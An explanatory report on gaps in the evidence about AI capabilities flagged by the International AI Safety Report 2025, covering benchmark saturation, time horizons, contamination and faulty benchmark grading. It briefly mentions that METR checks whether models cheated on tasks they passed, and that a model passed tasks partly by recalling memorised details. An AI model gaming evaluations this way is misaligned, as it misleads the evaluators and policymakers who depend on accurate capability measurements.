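# Evidence gaps on current AI capabilities in the International AI Safety Report 2025

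## What the January 2025 report said was missing

The International AI Safety Report is a series of reviews of the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and what techniques exist for managing those risks. General-purpose AI means models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as those behind chatbots. The first full edition came out on 29 January 2025. Its Section 1.2, "Current capabilities", ends by listing three gaps in the evidence, followed by two difficulties for policymakers. The gaps were that nobody kept an up-to-date index of what AI could do, test results often failed to hold on new data, and researchers had no common standard for measuring how much AI helps its users.

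### Mandate and authors

The series began at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the countries at the summit agreed to support an independent international report on the most advanced AI, and the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to lead it. The aims of the series, as listed in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), include an "up-to-date" understanding of the subject and "up-to-date syntheses" of the literature. A large expert report is hard to keep up to date because its writers have to stop taking in evidence weeks before it appears.

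According to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), 96 experts contributed to the January edition, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. (The UK government's web page for the report, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), gives a round figure of 100.) The writers had full discretion over the content and considered evidence published before 5 December 2024. Because the field moves quickly, they accepted some work that had not been peer reviewed, looking instead for signs of quality such as a clear account of methods and their limits. They recommend no specific policies, so the closing passage of Section 1.2 describes missing knowledge without saying what governments should do about it.

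### Why the measurement of capabilities matters

This section uses four terms. An evaluation is any systematic assessment of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. A benchmark is a fixed, standardised set of tasks on which researchers score and compare AI systems. An AI agent is a general-purpose AI system that plans and acts over many steps, using tools, with little human oversight. Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory or a way to organise its work. It can be as simple as access to a calculator, but more elaborate scaffolding can turn a model that only answers questions into an agent. The same model can therefore score quite differently with different scaffolding, so its capabilities can only be stated for a particular setup.

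Inaccurate capability tests can lead to poor safety decisions. Some of the risk management frameworks that companies and governments were developing in 2024 require specific safeguards when new evidence of a risk appears, while others require developers to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model. Under either kind, a developer can omit necessary safeguards if a test underrates a system, or pay for unnecessary ones if the test overrates it. The International AI Safety Report 2025 warns that existing frameworks and commitments depend on precise measurement, while capabilities are a "moving target" and hard even to define.

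The report's own figures give an idea of how fast capabilities were changing. GPQA Diamond is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that people without doctoral-level expertise fail even with internet access. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in June 2023, answered 33% correctly, slightly better than guessing. GPT-4o reached 49% in May 2024 and o1-preview 70% that September, about the level of people with a PhD in the relevant field. On a quality-checked part of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software engineering problems, the best agent's success rate rose from 22% to 45% between April and August 2024. Some of the GPQA gain came from letting o1-preview write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before it answered. Scores were therefore rising partly because developers had found better ways to run their models, which makes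 it harder to treat a score as a fixed property of the model.

According to the report, most experts agreed that the AI systems of late 2024 could help programmers with small and medium-sized tasks, converse fluently in many languages, and solve textbook science problems at up to graduate level. Most also agreed that these systems could not do useful household work through a robot, consistently avoid false statements, or carry out a multi-day programming or research project alone. The state of the evidence mattered most for the many capabilities that fell between these two groups.

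### The three evidence gaps

The first gap listed in the closing passage is that there is "no consistently up-to-date comprehensive index" of AI capabilities. According to the report, evidence dates quickly because developers release new models and researchers find new inference-time enhancements, which are techniques that get better results from a model without changing the model itself. Researchers' knowledge comes from "a relatively ad hoc patchwork of academic and industry publications", which is hard to assemble into one picture. Ideally, policymakers would have evidence that is "up to date, reliable, standardised and comprehensive".

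The report cites no source for this item, which is understandable for a claim that something does not exist. The best support is Section 1.2 itself, which had to combine developers' announcements, academic papers and figures compiled by the research group Epoch AI to describe the systems of a single year. These sources used different tests and setups.

Second, the report says that evaluations "often do not replicate on new data", and it describes two ways this happens. Sometimes researchers rerun the same experiment and get a different result, which suggests that the original measurement was unstable. In other cases, the result changes when they test the system on different examples of the same kind of task, which suggests that the original examples were a poor sample of the task. The report cites a single source here and gives no failure rate, so "often" is a judgement that readers can't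 check from the passage.

The report suggests running evaluations on large and diverse datasets that grow over time. This conflicts slightly with the wish for standardised evidence under the first item. Benchmark scores for a model from March and a model from September are comparable because both models faced the same tasks. If the organisers add new tasks in between, some of the difference between the scores may come from the change in the test. They can correct for this by rerunning old models on the enlarged set, but that costs money and requires the old models to still be available.

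The third gap is the absence of "common standards for measuring how AI augments human capabilities". The report calls this uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with AI than with the tools they already had, such as a search engine or a textbook. It notes that uplift is tested for the misuse of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, though the details are often confidential, and that there is no shared method that could inform the public. Without one, it is difficult to interpret the estimates elsewhere in Section 1.2 that a single coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, raised programmers' productivity by 8–22% or by 56%.

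### The two challenges for policymakers

The first challenge is close to the third gap. Standardised measures such as multiple-choice tests may fail to capture what AI systems can do "in the contexts that are most relevant to their risks", and the report's example is a person using AI as an aid. GPQA Diamond, for instance, measures how many questions a model answers correctly on its own. A policymaker worried about misuse wants to know what a person with limited training could accomplish with the model's help, which also depends on whether the person asks sensible questions, notices errors and can act on the answers. A model with a high score might therefore be of little help in practice, and one with a mediocre score might still help a lot if it is very good at the one step where people usually get stuck.

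The second challenge is that models keep improving after their developers have tested them. Other people can fine-tune a model (train it further on a smaller dataset) or add inference-time enhancements. These changes fall "outside the scope of tests by developers of the base model" and can alter the risks of a model already in public use.

The January report has better numbers here than for any of the three gaps. It cites a review of 16 enhancement methods, most of which needed less than 1% of the computing power used in the model's initial training. The gain was roughly what a developer would expect from using five times as much computing power in that training. Two further studies found that capabilities rose approximately with the logarithm of inference-time computation, the computing power that a system uses while working on a particular problem. Each doubling of that computation therefore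 adds about the same amount to the score. Someone with more computing power than the original tester can get more out of the same model, but each further gain of the same size takes twice as much additional computation as the last.

Developers can reduce this problem by testing models with good scaffolding, careful prompts and ample computing power, and the report recommends investing in such tests. Testing cannot eliminate the problem, because nobody can test a model with a technique that does not exist yet. The report predicts that policy "robust to this kind of continuous change" will be difficult to design.

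### Related worries outside the list

People often raise several other complaints about AI testing alongside these five points, but the closing passage does not include them.

Two problems with the evidence appear earlier in Section 1.2. The first is that AI systems have uneven abilities by human standards. In two studies the report cites, language models failed more often at counting and arithmetic when the numbers involved were rare in their training data. The second is that their success depends on the examples in the test and on how the user words the request. One success shows that a system can do something, but repeated failures may only show that nobody has found the right prompt. A regulator who wants assurance that a model cannot help with a dangerous task therefore has to rely on failures, which are weaker evidence than successes.

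In the October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) warn that contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can inflate scores. Contamination is one possible reason why a result fails on new data. Removing it would leave others, such as a small or unrepresentative sample of tasks.

Companies can use a system internally before, or instead of, offering it to customers. The International AI Safety Report 2025 states in Section 1.1, on how developers build general-purpose AI, that "very little is publicly known" about this. Section 1.2 focuses on publicly available models and systems, and even a perfect index of those would have provided little information about the strongest systems inside the companies.

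### OpenAI's o3 and the cut-off date

The evidence in the January report had begun to age before publication. Less than four weeks after the evidence cut-off on 5 December 2024, OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3. Bengio added a Chair's note at the front of the report, with a chart of scores that runs to December 2024 and places o3 at the date of its announcement. Footnotes in several places, including the summary box that opens Section 1.2, refer readers to the note.

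According to Bengio, o3 performed significantly better than any previous model on some of the field's hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. It beat many, but not all, human experts on some of these tests. It also achieved a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, including him, had until recently thought was out of reach. He asked readers of the risk assessments to keep in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the report was written.

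It is harder to say how much had gone out of date. OpenAI had not yet released o3, and Bengio wrote that there was "no public information about its real-world capabilities", especially on more open-ended tasks. The evidence could neither confirm nor rule out major new risks. The chart's caption also attributes part of the performance of recent models, including o3, to improved scaffolding and more computation at test time. Although o3 set record scores, the available tests could not show whether it also changed the list of things that AI could not do, such as finishing a multi-day project alone.

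### The publications in order

In October 2025, Bengio and the second report's lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a single annual report could no longer keep up, and introduced shorter, more frequent "Key Updates". Their example was the reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before answering. Such models were a recent development with uncertain implications in January, but by October they had become an everyday tool for millions of people.

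The series so far consists of five publications:

- 17 May 2024: the Interim Report, or UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and technical methods for reducing the risks.
- 29 January 2025: the first full report, on the same subjects.
- 15 October 2025: the First Key Update, on capabilities and their implications for risk. The date is from the Australian government's *First key update* (2025).
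- 25 November 2025: the Second Key Update, on technical safeguards and risk management, with the date from the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025).
- 3 February 2026: the second full report, on capabilities, emerging risks and risk management, with the date from PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) draw on evidence from before December 2025.

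The Australian government's page on the November update, last revised on 1 June 2026, still puts the total number of Key Updates at two. A United Nations scientific panel on AI released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio also co-chairs that panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa, but it is a separate body with a wider remit that includes human rights, culture and child safety.

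## The first gap: no up-to-date index of AI capabilities

A useful index of AI capabilities would show what each current system can do and let readers compare systems. Such an index goes out of date because its benchmarks become too easy as AI systems improve, and because the same model can score much higher when somebody improves the software and instructions around it.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the top that it no longer tells them apart. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, came close to saturation in under three years. The leading score rose from GPT-4's 33% in June 2023 to over 80% in the second full report, of February 2026. The usable range is also narrower than 0 to 100%. Guessing among four options gives 25% on average, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) points out that errors in a benchmark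 can keep scores from ever reaching 100%. GPT-4 was therefore only 8 points above chance, and a system in the 80s has less than 20 points left in which to show improvement.

AI scores rose faster on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the leading AI models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. An annual report published that spring would have described the test as almost entirely beyond AI, and would have been badly wrong well before the next edition.

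A benchmark can only measure progress among systems for which it is neither much too hard nor much too easy. Ho and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's first GPT model and its successor GPT-2 would both score 0% on it, even though GPT-2 is much more capable. On WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, o1 and o3 would probably both get almost everything right.

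### One model, several scores

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, the first model to do so. ARC Prize verified the 100% score, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The standard setup is better for comparing models because they all face the same conditions, while the adapted one better shows what this model can do when people who know it well prepare it for the test.

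Testers use the word elicitation for the effort put into getting a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. It seems to be cheap for what it buys. The review of 16 enhancement methods cited in the January 2025 report found typical gains worth about five times more pre-training, the initial and most expensive stage of training, at a small fraction of the cost. The same report estimated that developers of the leading models were increasing their pre-training compute about fourfold each year. At that rate a fivefold increase takes about 14 months, so one cheap method could be worth more than a year of ordinary scaling. (The gains from several methods probably don't simply add up, since two methods may correct the same mistakes.)

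Careful testing takes a lot of time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, needs at least one to two weeks to test a new model, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its staff first try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a suitable scaffold and fix failures caused by the setup. They then run the full set of tasks, with limits on time and on how much text the model can produce. Afterwards they check whether those limits were too tight and whether the model cheated on any of the tasks it passed. The result holds only for that model with that scaffold and those limits.

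This is why a failed test cannot prove that a capability is absent. A tester with only the standard setup would have accurately recorded GPT-6.2 Astra as falling about 30 points short on ARC-AGI-3, but would have been wrong to conclude that the model was incapable of earning those points.

The January 2025 report identified a second challenge for policymakers, which was that better setups can appear after a model's release. A regulator could demand a safety margin, for example by treating a model that comes near a danger threshold as if it had crossed it. The right size for the margin is hard to determine because it depends on future techniques.

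### Joining benchmarks into one scale

Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, tried to get around saturation by combining many benchmarks. If one group of models has taken an easy test and a medium one, and another group has taken the medium test and a hard one, the medium test links the two groups. The researchers can then compare models that never took the same test. Their formula is:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

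C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty, and it is high when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard. The function σ keeps the result between 0% and 100%. Only the difference between C and D matters, so the scale has no natural zero. The researchers fixed the scale by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1.

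On this scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. The formula predicts WinoGrande scores of σ(1.60), or 83%, for GPT-4 and σ(2.65), or 93%, for GPT-5. On a hypothetical harder benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 4, GPT-4 would score σ(−2.0), or 12%, and GPT-5 would score σ(2.2), or 90%. The same 1.05-unit difference in capability produces a gap of 10 points on WinoGrande, which is nearly saturated, and 78 points on the harder benchmark.

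The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. These cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, which shows how patchy the published record is. They found that the leading models' capabilities had risen by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach with continuously updated data, and is probably the closest thing to the index that the January 2025 report found missing. But it deals with saturation much better than with differences in setup. Ho and colleagues took some scores from Epoch AI's own consistent tests and others from outside sources, which generally did not use the same scaffold for every model. They also think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had yet done well on them, so the scale is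 least certain at the top, where policymakers most need it.

### Time horizons

A capability of 2.65 has no obvious practical meaning. METR's measure, the time horizon, has a more intuitive unit. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt its tasks. For most tasks, the human time is the average (geometric mean) of the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times each. METR fits a logistic curve, which has the same S-shape as σ above, to predict each agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

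For example, the second full report gives success rates of 50% on tasks of about 120 minutes and 80% on tasks of about 25 minutes, which are odds of one and four successes per failure, respectively. Because the curve uses the logarithm of time, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds by the same factor. There are about 2.26 doublings between 25 and 120 minutes, so the factor is about 0.54. Eight hours is two doublings beyond 120 minutes, which lowers the odds to about 0.29 successes per failure, or a 23% chance of success.

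| Human time for the task | Chance of success on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer, so an agent with a two-hour horizon will fail many half-hour tasks and complete some that take a full day. On the same curve, its success rate reaches 99% only for tasks of about 40 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, partly because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.

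All this depends on the logistic curve being right. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by letting the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI take a more flexible shape. He found it close to a straight line in most places but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. This has fairly little effect on the extrapolation to eight hours, since almost all of the range from 25 minutes to eight hours lies in the straight part. It matters more for short tasks, because the logistic curve predicts 97% success on two-minute tasks, whereas Fithian's result suggests that these are almost as hard for AI as half-hour ones.

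Readers also often misunderstand the unit. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on each two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

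### From 18 minutes to 27 hours

The January 2025 report could say little more about agents than that they managed tasks of low to medium complexity and failed when there were many steps. Time horizons allowed a more precise account. In the First Key Update of October 2025, Bengio reported that the leading 50% time horizon had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, recounts predicting in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, held by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours, and by March the forecast already seemed much too conservative to her.

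In November 2026, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). In the rest of the post's title, METR describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

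These figures do not form a consistent series. Doubling 12 hours every 3.6 months from February 2026 would give nearly 70 hours by November. But METR changed the tasks in between, and the 12-hour estimate was already very uncertain. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 could solve nearly all of the old tasks, so the task length at which it would fail half the time was near or beyond the longest tasks in the set, and the estimate of that length depended on a handful of results.

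METR had tried to prevent this in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) by enlarging its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raising the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The measure was designed to last longer than an ordinary benchmark, but it needed replacing within months. By May, METR had to add a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Longer tasks are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over a million dollars, not including the cost of designing the tasks. Faisal reports that most of the human times in METR's new set are estimates. Estimating avoids much of this expense but makes human time a less certain unit of measurement.

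Uncertainty in the human times affects estimates of the current level of AI capabilities more than estimates of the speed of progress. ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous writer, reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) to allow for this uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

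Work that needs judgement is harder still to measure, because no program can check the answer. METR included some tasks of this kind in its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers did not consider any of the designs useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier had been clearly below it. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. With so few of these tasks, METR cannot yet fit a trend to them as it does for software.

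### Jagged capabilities and the case for a single number

The second full report uses the term "jagged capabilities" for strong performance on some hard tasks together with failure on some easy ones. A single number can't show this. METR, which acknowledges the problem, draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cyber security. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A 27-hour horizon for software is therefore weak evidence of the horizon for other work, such as legal negotiation.

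The choice of tests can also distort the trend. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have focused on these subjects, partly because computers can check the answers automatically, which provides a clear training signal. An index made up largely of such tests could show an acceleration that has not occurred in other subjects.

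Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*. He argues that we can't say one model was a big leap and another a small step without a scale on which one extra unit always means the same amount of improvement, as with degrees Celsius. No existing measure of AI capability has this property. In Fithian's results, for example, going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

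Ho and colleagues concede that a single number cannot cleanly capture a model's capabilities. They used one to find out whether the simplest version would be informative, and they argue that it predicts quite a lot. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained on average 81% of the variation between models. Their capability estimates also tracked METR's time horizons more closely than GPQA Diamond scores did. The formula's errors can be informative too. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one involving images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark, which suggests that the companies had specialised.

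This seems a good reply for anyone who wants to know how fast AI is advancing or which models lead. It is much weaker for a regulator worried about one dangerous skill, since a model with a middling average could be exceptional at that skill. A high index score also doesn't guarantee good performance on ordinary work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index still fell short of its standard for employees. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from index scores are 33 times longer than those OpenAI measured on its own internal work and 41 times longer than Google's.

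### Attempts at a wider synthesis

The second full report concluded in February 2026 that no single, continuously updated synthesis of the evidence existed. Epoch AI continuously updates its index, but the index condenses scores without assessing the evidence behind them. METR warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. At one point in 2026, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models for which METR had no time horizon.

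Two official publications might have changed this verdict. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, after the evidence cut-off for the second full report. The *Trends Report* draws on the institute's own tests, including some in sensitive areas such as biology and cyber security, where outsiders see few results. That makes it valuable, but it covers only one institute's tests of models available up to a particular date.

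The United Nations scientific panel's preliminary report of July 2026 has the opposite strengths, being international and broad. But its text is also fixed on publication, so it cannot include a change like the one on ARC-AGI-3 between March and November until the next edition. Neither publication is a continuously updated index, so the second report's conclusion still holds in December 2026.

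## The second gap: test scores that do not carry over to new data or real work

The January 2025 report claims that evaluations "often do not replicate on new data", citing a single position paper about machine learning in general. In *Position*, Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) collect results that later researchers could not reproduce. In one case, a properly tuned older type of language model beat the newer models thought to have replaced it. In another, a review found that machine learning was no better at clinical prediction than logistic regression, a standard statistical method. These examples are not tests of chatbots, and Herrmann and colleagues write that "we do not know how much" published research has the problem. The paper therefore supports the word "often" only indirectly.

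Their argument about sampling applies more directly to AI benchmarks. A pollster can generalise from a thousand voters because they are drawn from a known electorate. Nobody has defined the full set of software problems or mathematics questions that a benchmark is meant to represent, so a score on one collection does not guarantee a similar score on another.

Better evidence on general-purpose AI has appeared since. A model's score may not carry over because its training data included the answers, because small changes to a question lead it to answer wrongly, or because it answers the same question inconsistently, sometimes correctly and sometimes not.

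### SWE-bench Verified and contamination

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI programming. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each of its 500 tasks comes from a reported problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects that the project's developers later fixed. The AI system gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change. A program runs two sets of tests that the system has not seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass if the change works. The other set passed before and must still pass, to check that the change broke nothing else. The system solves a task only if its change passes every test.

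The First Key Update reported that the best models' scores rose from almost 0% at the beginning of 2024 to about 40% late that year, and to over 60% less than a year later. Scores seem to dip after August 2024 because the January report's figure of 45% for that month comes from a different source. By February 2026 the record was 80.9%.

The projects are public and developers train models on public code, so a model may have seen the fixes. The Key Update cites *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, in which Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) asked models to reproduce code from the benchmark and counted how many runs of five consecutive words or symbols matched the original. Up to 35% of the runs matched, compared with at most 18% for similar tasks from other coding benchmarks.

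The difference between the two figures matters more than the 35% itself, because programmers follow conventions and some of a model's code will match the original even if the model has never seen it. The extra 17 points are good evidence that models had seen this code before. They don't show that anybody trained a model on the benchmark, since the same code is in the projects' public repositories. They also don't show how many tasks the models would have failed without that exposure. Both figures are maximums, so a typical model may have memorised less.

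OpenAI found more direct evidence by having GPT-5 question three other models about what they could recall of each task, for 15 turns per task. Given only a task's identification number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the task description and the exact fix, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed some of them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest examples for leaks.

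Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, estimated how much this familiarity helps. They disguised the tasks by renaming files, functions and classes (QuerySet could become LedgerSuite), reordering definitions, rewriting code near the bug and rewording the problem. None of these changes affected what the code does.

| Model | Original tasks | Disguised tasks | Fall in points |
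|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

Gemini's larger fall is not comparable with the others, because the researchers tested Gemini only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of contamination. For the other three models, they also tested each change separately. Changing only the names lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the problem lowered them by at most 2 points.

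Strange names might simply make code harder to understand, even for a model that had never seen it. To test this, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks that were newer than the model. It solved 17.3% of them (19 tasks) with or without the disguise. A drop proportional to the earlier one would have been only four or five tasks, so this result is weak evidence by itself. The number of actions the model took is stronger evidence. The disguise raised it by 76% on SWE-bench Verified but by only 8% on the newer tasks. The model had apparently memorized where things were in the older projects and had to search for them once the names changed.

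Even so, DeepSeek's model solved two-thirds of the disguised tasks, which suggests that memorization explains only part of the rise in scores since 2024.

### Faulty marking and the search for a replacement

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 because of contamination and faulty marking. It had engineers audit 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve, and the engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the hidden tests require a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails.

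That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A system that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%, so the record of 80.9% was already close to the most that could be expected without prior knowledge of the tasks. Some models also passed tasks they arguably should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a setting that the task description did not specify, and in its written reasoning the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced that setting.

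OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken too, and it withdrew its recommendation. A model that scores 80% must have passed some of the broken tasks. This is possible because, although some tests reject good solutions, others are so lax that an incomplete fix passes.

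SWE-bench Verified is still used. Epoch AI labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, but the page also describes the 484 tasks that Epoch AI uses for its own evaluations. In September 2026, Chen and colleagues still called the benchmark widely adopted. A likely reason is that it lets researchers compare a new system with two years of earlier results.

### Sensitivity to wording

The January 2025 report said that adding irrelevant sentences to primary-school mathematics problems lowered the accuracy of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, by 17.5%. The First Key Update said that rephrasing questions could lower the performance of reasoning models by as much as 65%. Both figures come from the same study, but the Key Update describes the 65% figure incorrectly.

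*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 questions from a popular set of school maths problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the range for the new versions, which may be a sign of contamination. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. For GPT-4o, one of the stronger models, the overall difference between the original and new versions was negligible.

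The large falls came from a separate experiment, in which the researchers added a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and a small Llama model from Meta both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The fall of over 65% was for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model that is not a reasoning model. That figure measures the effect of adding misleading information, not of rephrasing the question, and we can learn little from it about how reasoning models perform.

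*Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) subtly changed the conditions of familiar, easy problems in Chinese. Leading models' performance fell by more than 50%, apparently because they recited the solution to the original version. Adding instructions or worked examples did not fix this.

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that language models are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead try to copy reasoning steps from their training data.

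This is hard to reconcile with AI's mathematical results in 2026. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an open problem about how closely computers can approximate the best answer to hard optimisation problems. The proof came with a formal version for Lean, a program that checks every step. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof invents a completely new construction. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with the help of AI, followed in November. Contamination doesn't explain these results, because the training data cannot have contained the solution to an open problem.

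The criticism that models are unreliable still holds. A search for a proof can fail a thousand times and still work, because a checker discards the failures and one success is enough, but someone who asks a chatbot about Oliver's kiwis usually has no checker and takes the first answer. A high score on famous questions can also still overstate performance on unfamiliar ones. Plain rewording now seems to be a minor problem, at least in programming, where it reduced the performance of the models that Chen and colleagues tested very little.

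### Inconsistency between tries

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) measured reliability on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When models had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average for these five fell to 86%.

A small error rate can have this effect because errors add up over repeated tries. If a model has a 97% chance of answering correctly on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of being right on, say, five tries in a row is 0.97⁵, or about 86%. But real errors need not be independent. A model that always failed the same 3% of questions and never failed the others would still score 97% after any number of tries. The fall to 86% therefore suggests that the models can answer many of the questions they miss, but not every time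 or not in every version.

The researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so the error rates are probably higher than on easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. This is a good example of jagged capabilities, since models were misreading pictures that most people find easy in the same autumn that AI settled the Unique Games Conjecture.

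Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure how well a model performs at its best but don't show how badly it performs at its worst. A chemist who wants ten ideas for an experiment benefits from a model whose best answers are very good, while a hospital that wants to automate its prescriptions needs one whose worst answers are still acceptable.

### From new questions to real work

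Work usually involves many steps, which makes reliability more important. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time, and never corrects a mistake, has only a 54% chance of getting through 20 steps. This estimate is too pessimistic for good agents, which notice and repair many of their errors. But it also assumes a constant error rate, which may be too generous, since Mirzadeh and colleagues found that accuracy fell at an increasing rate as they added clauses to a problem.

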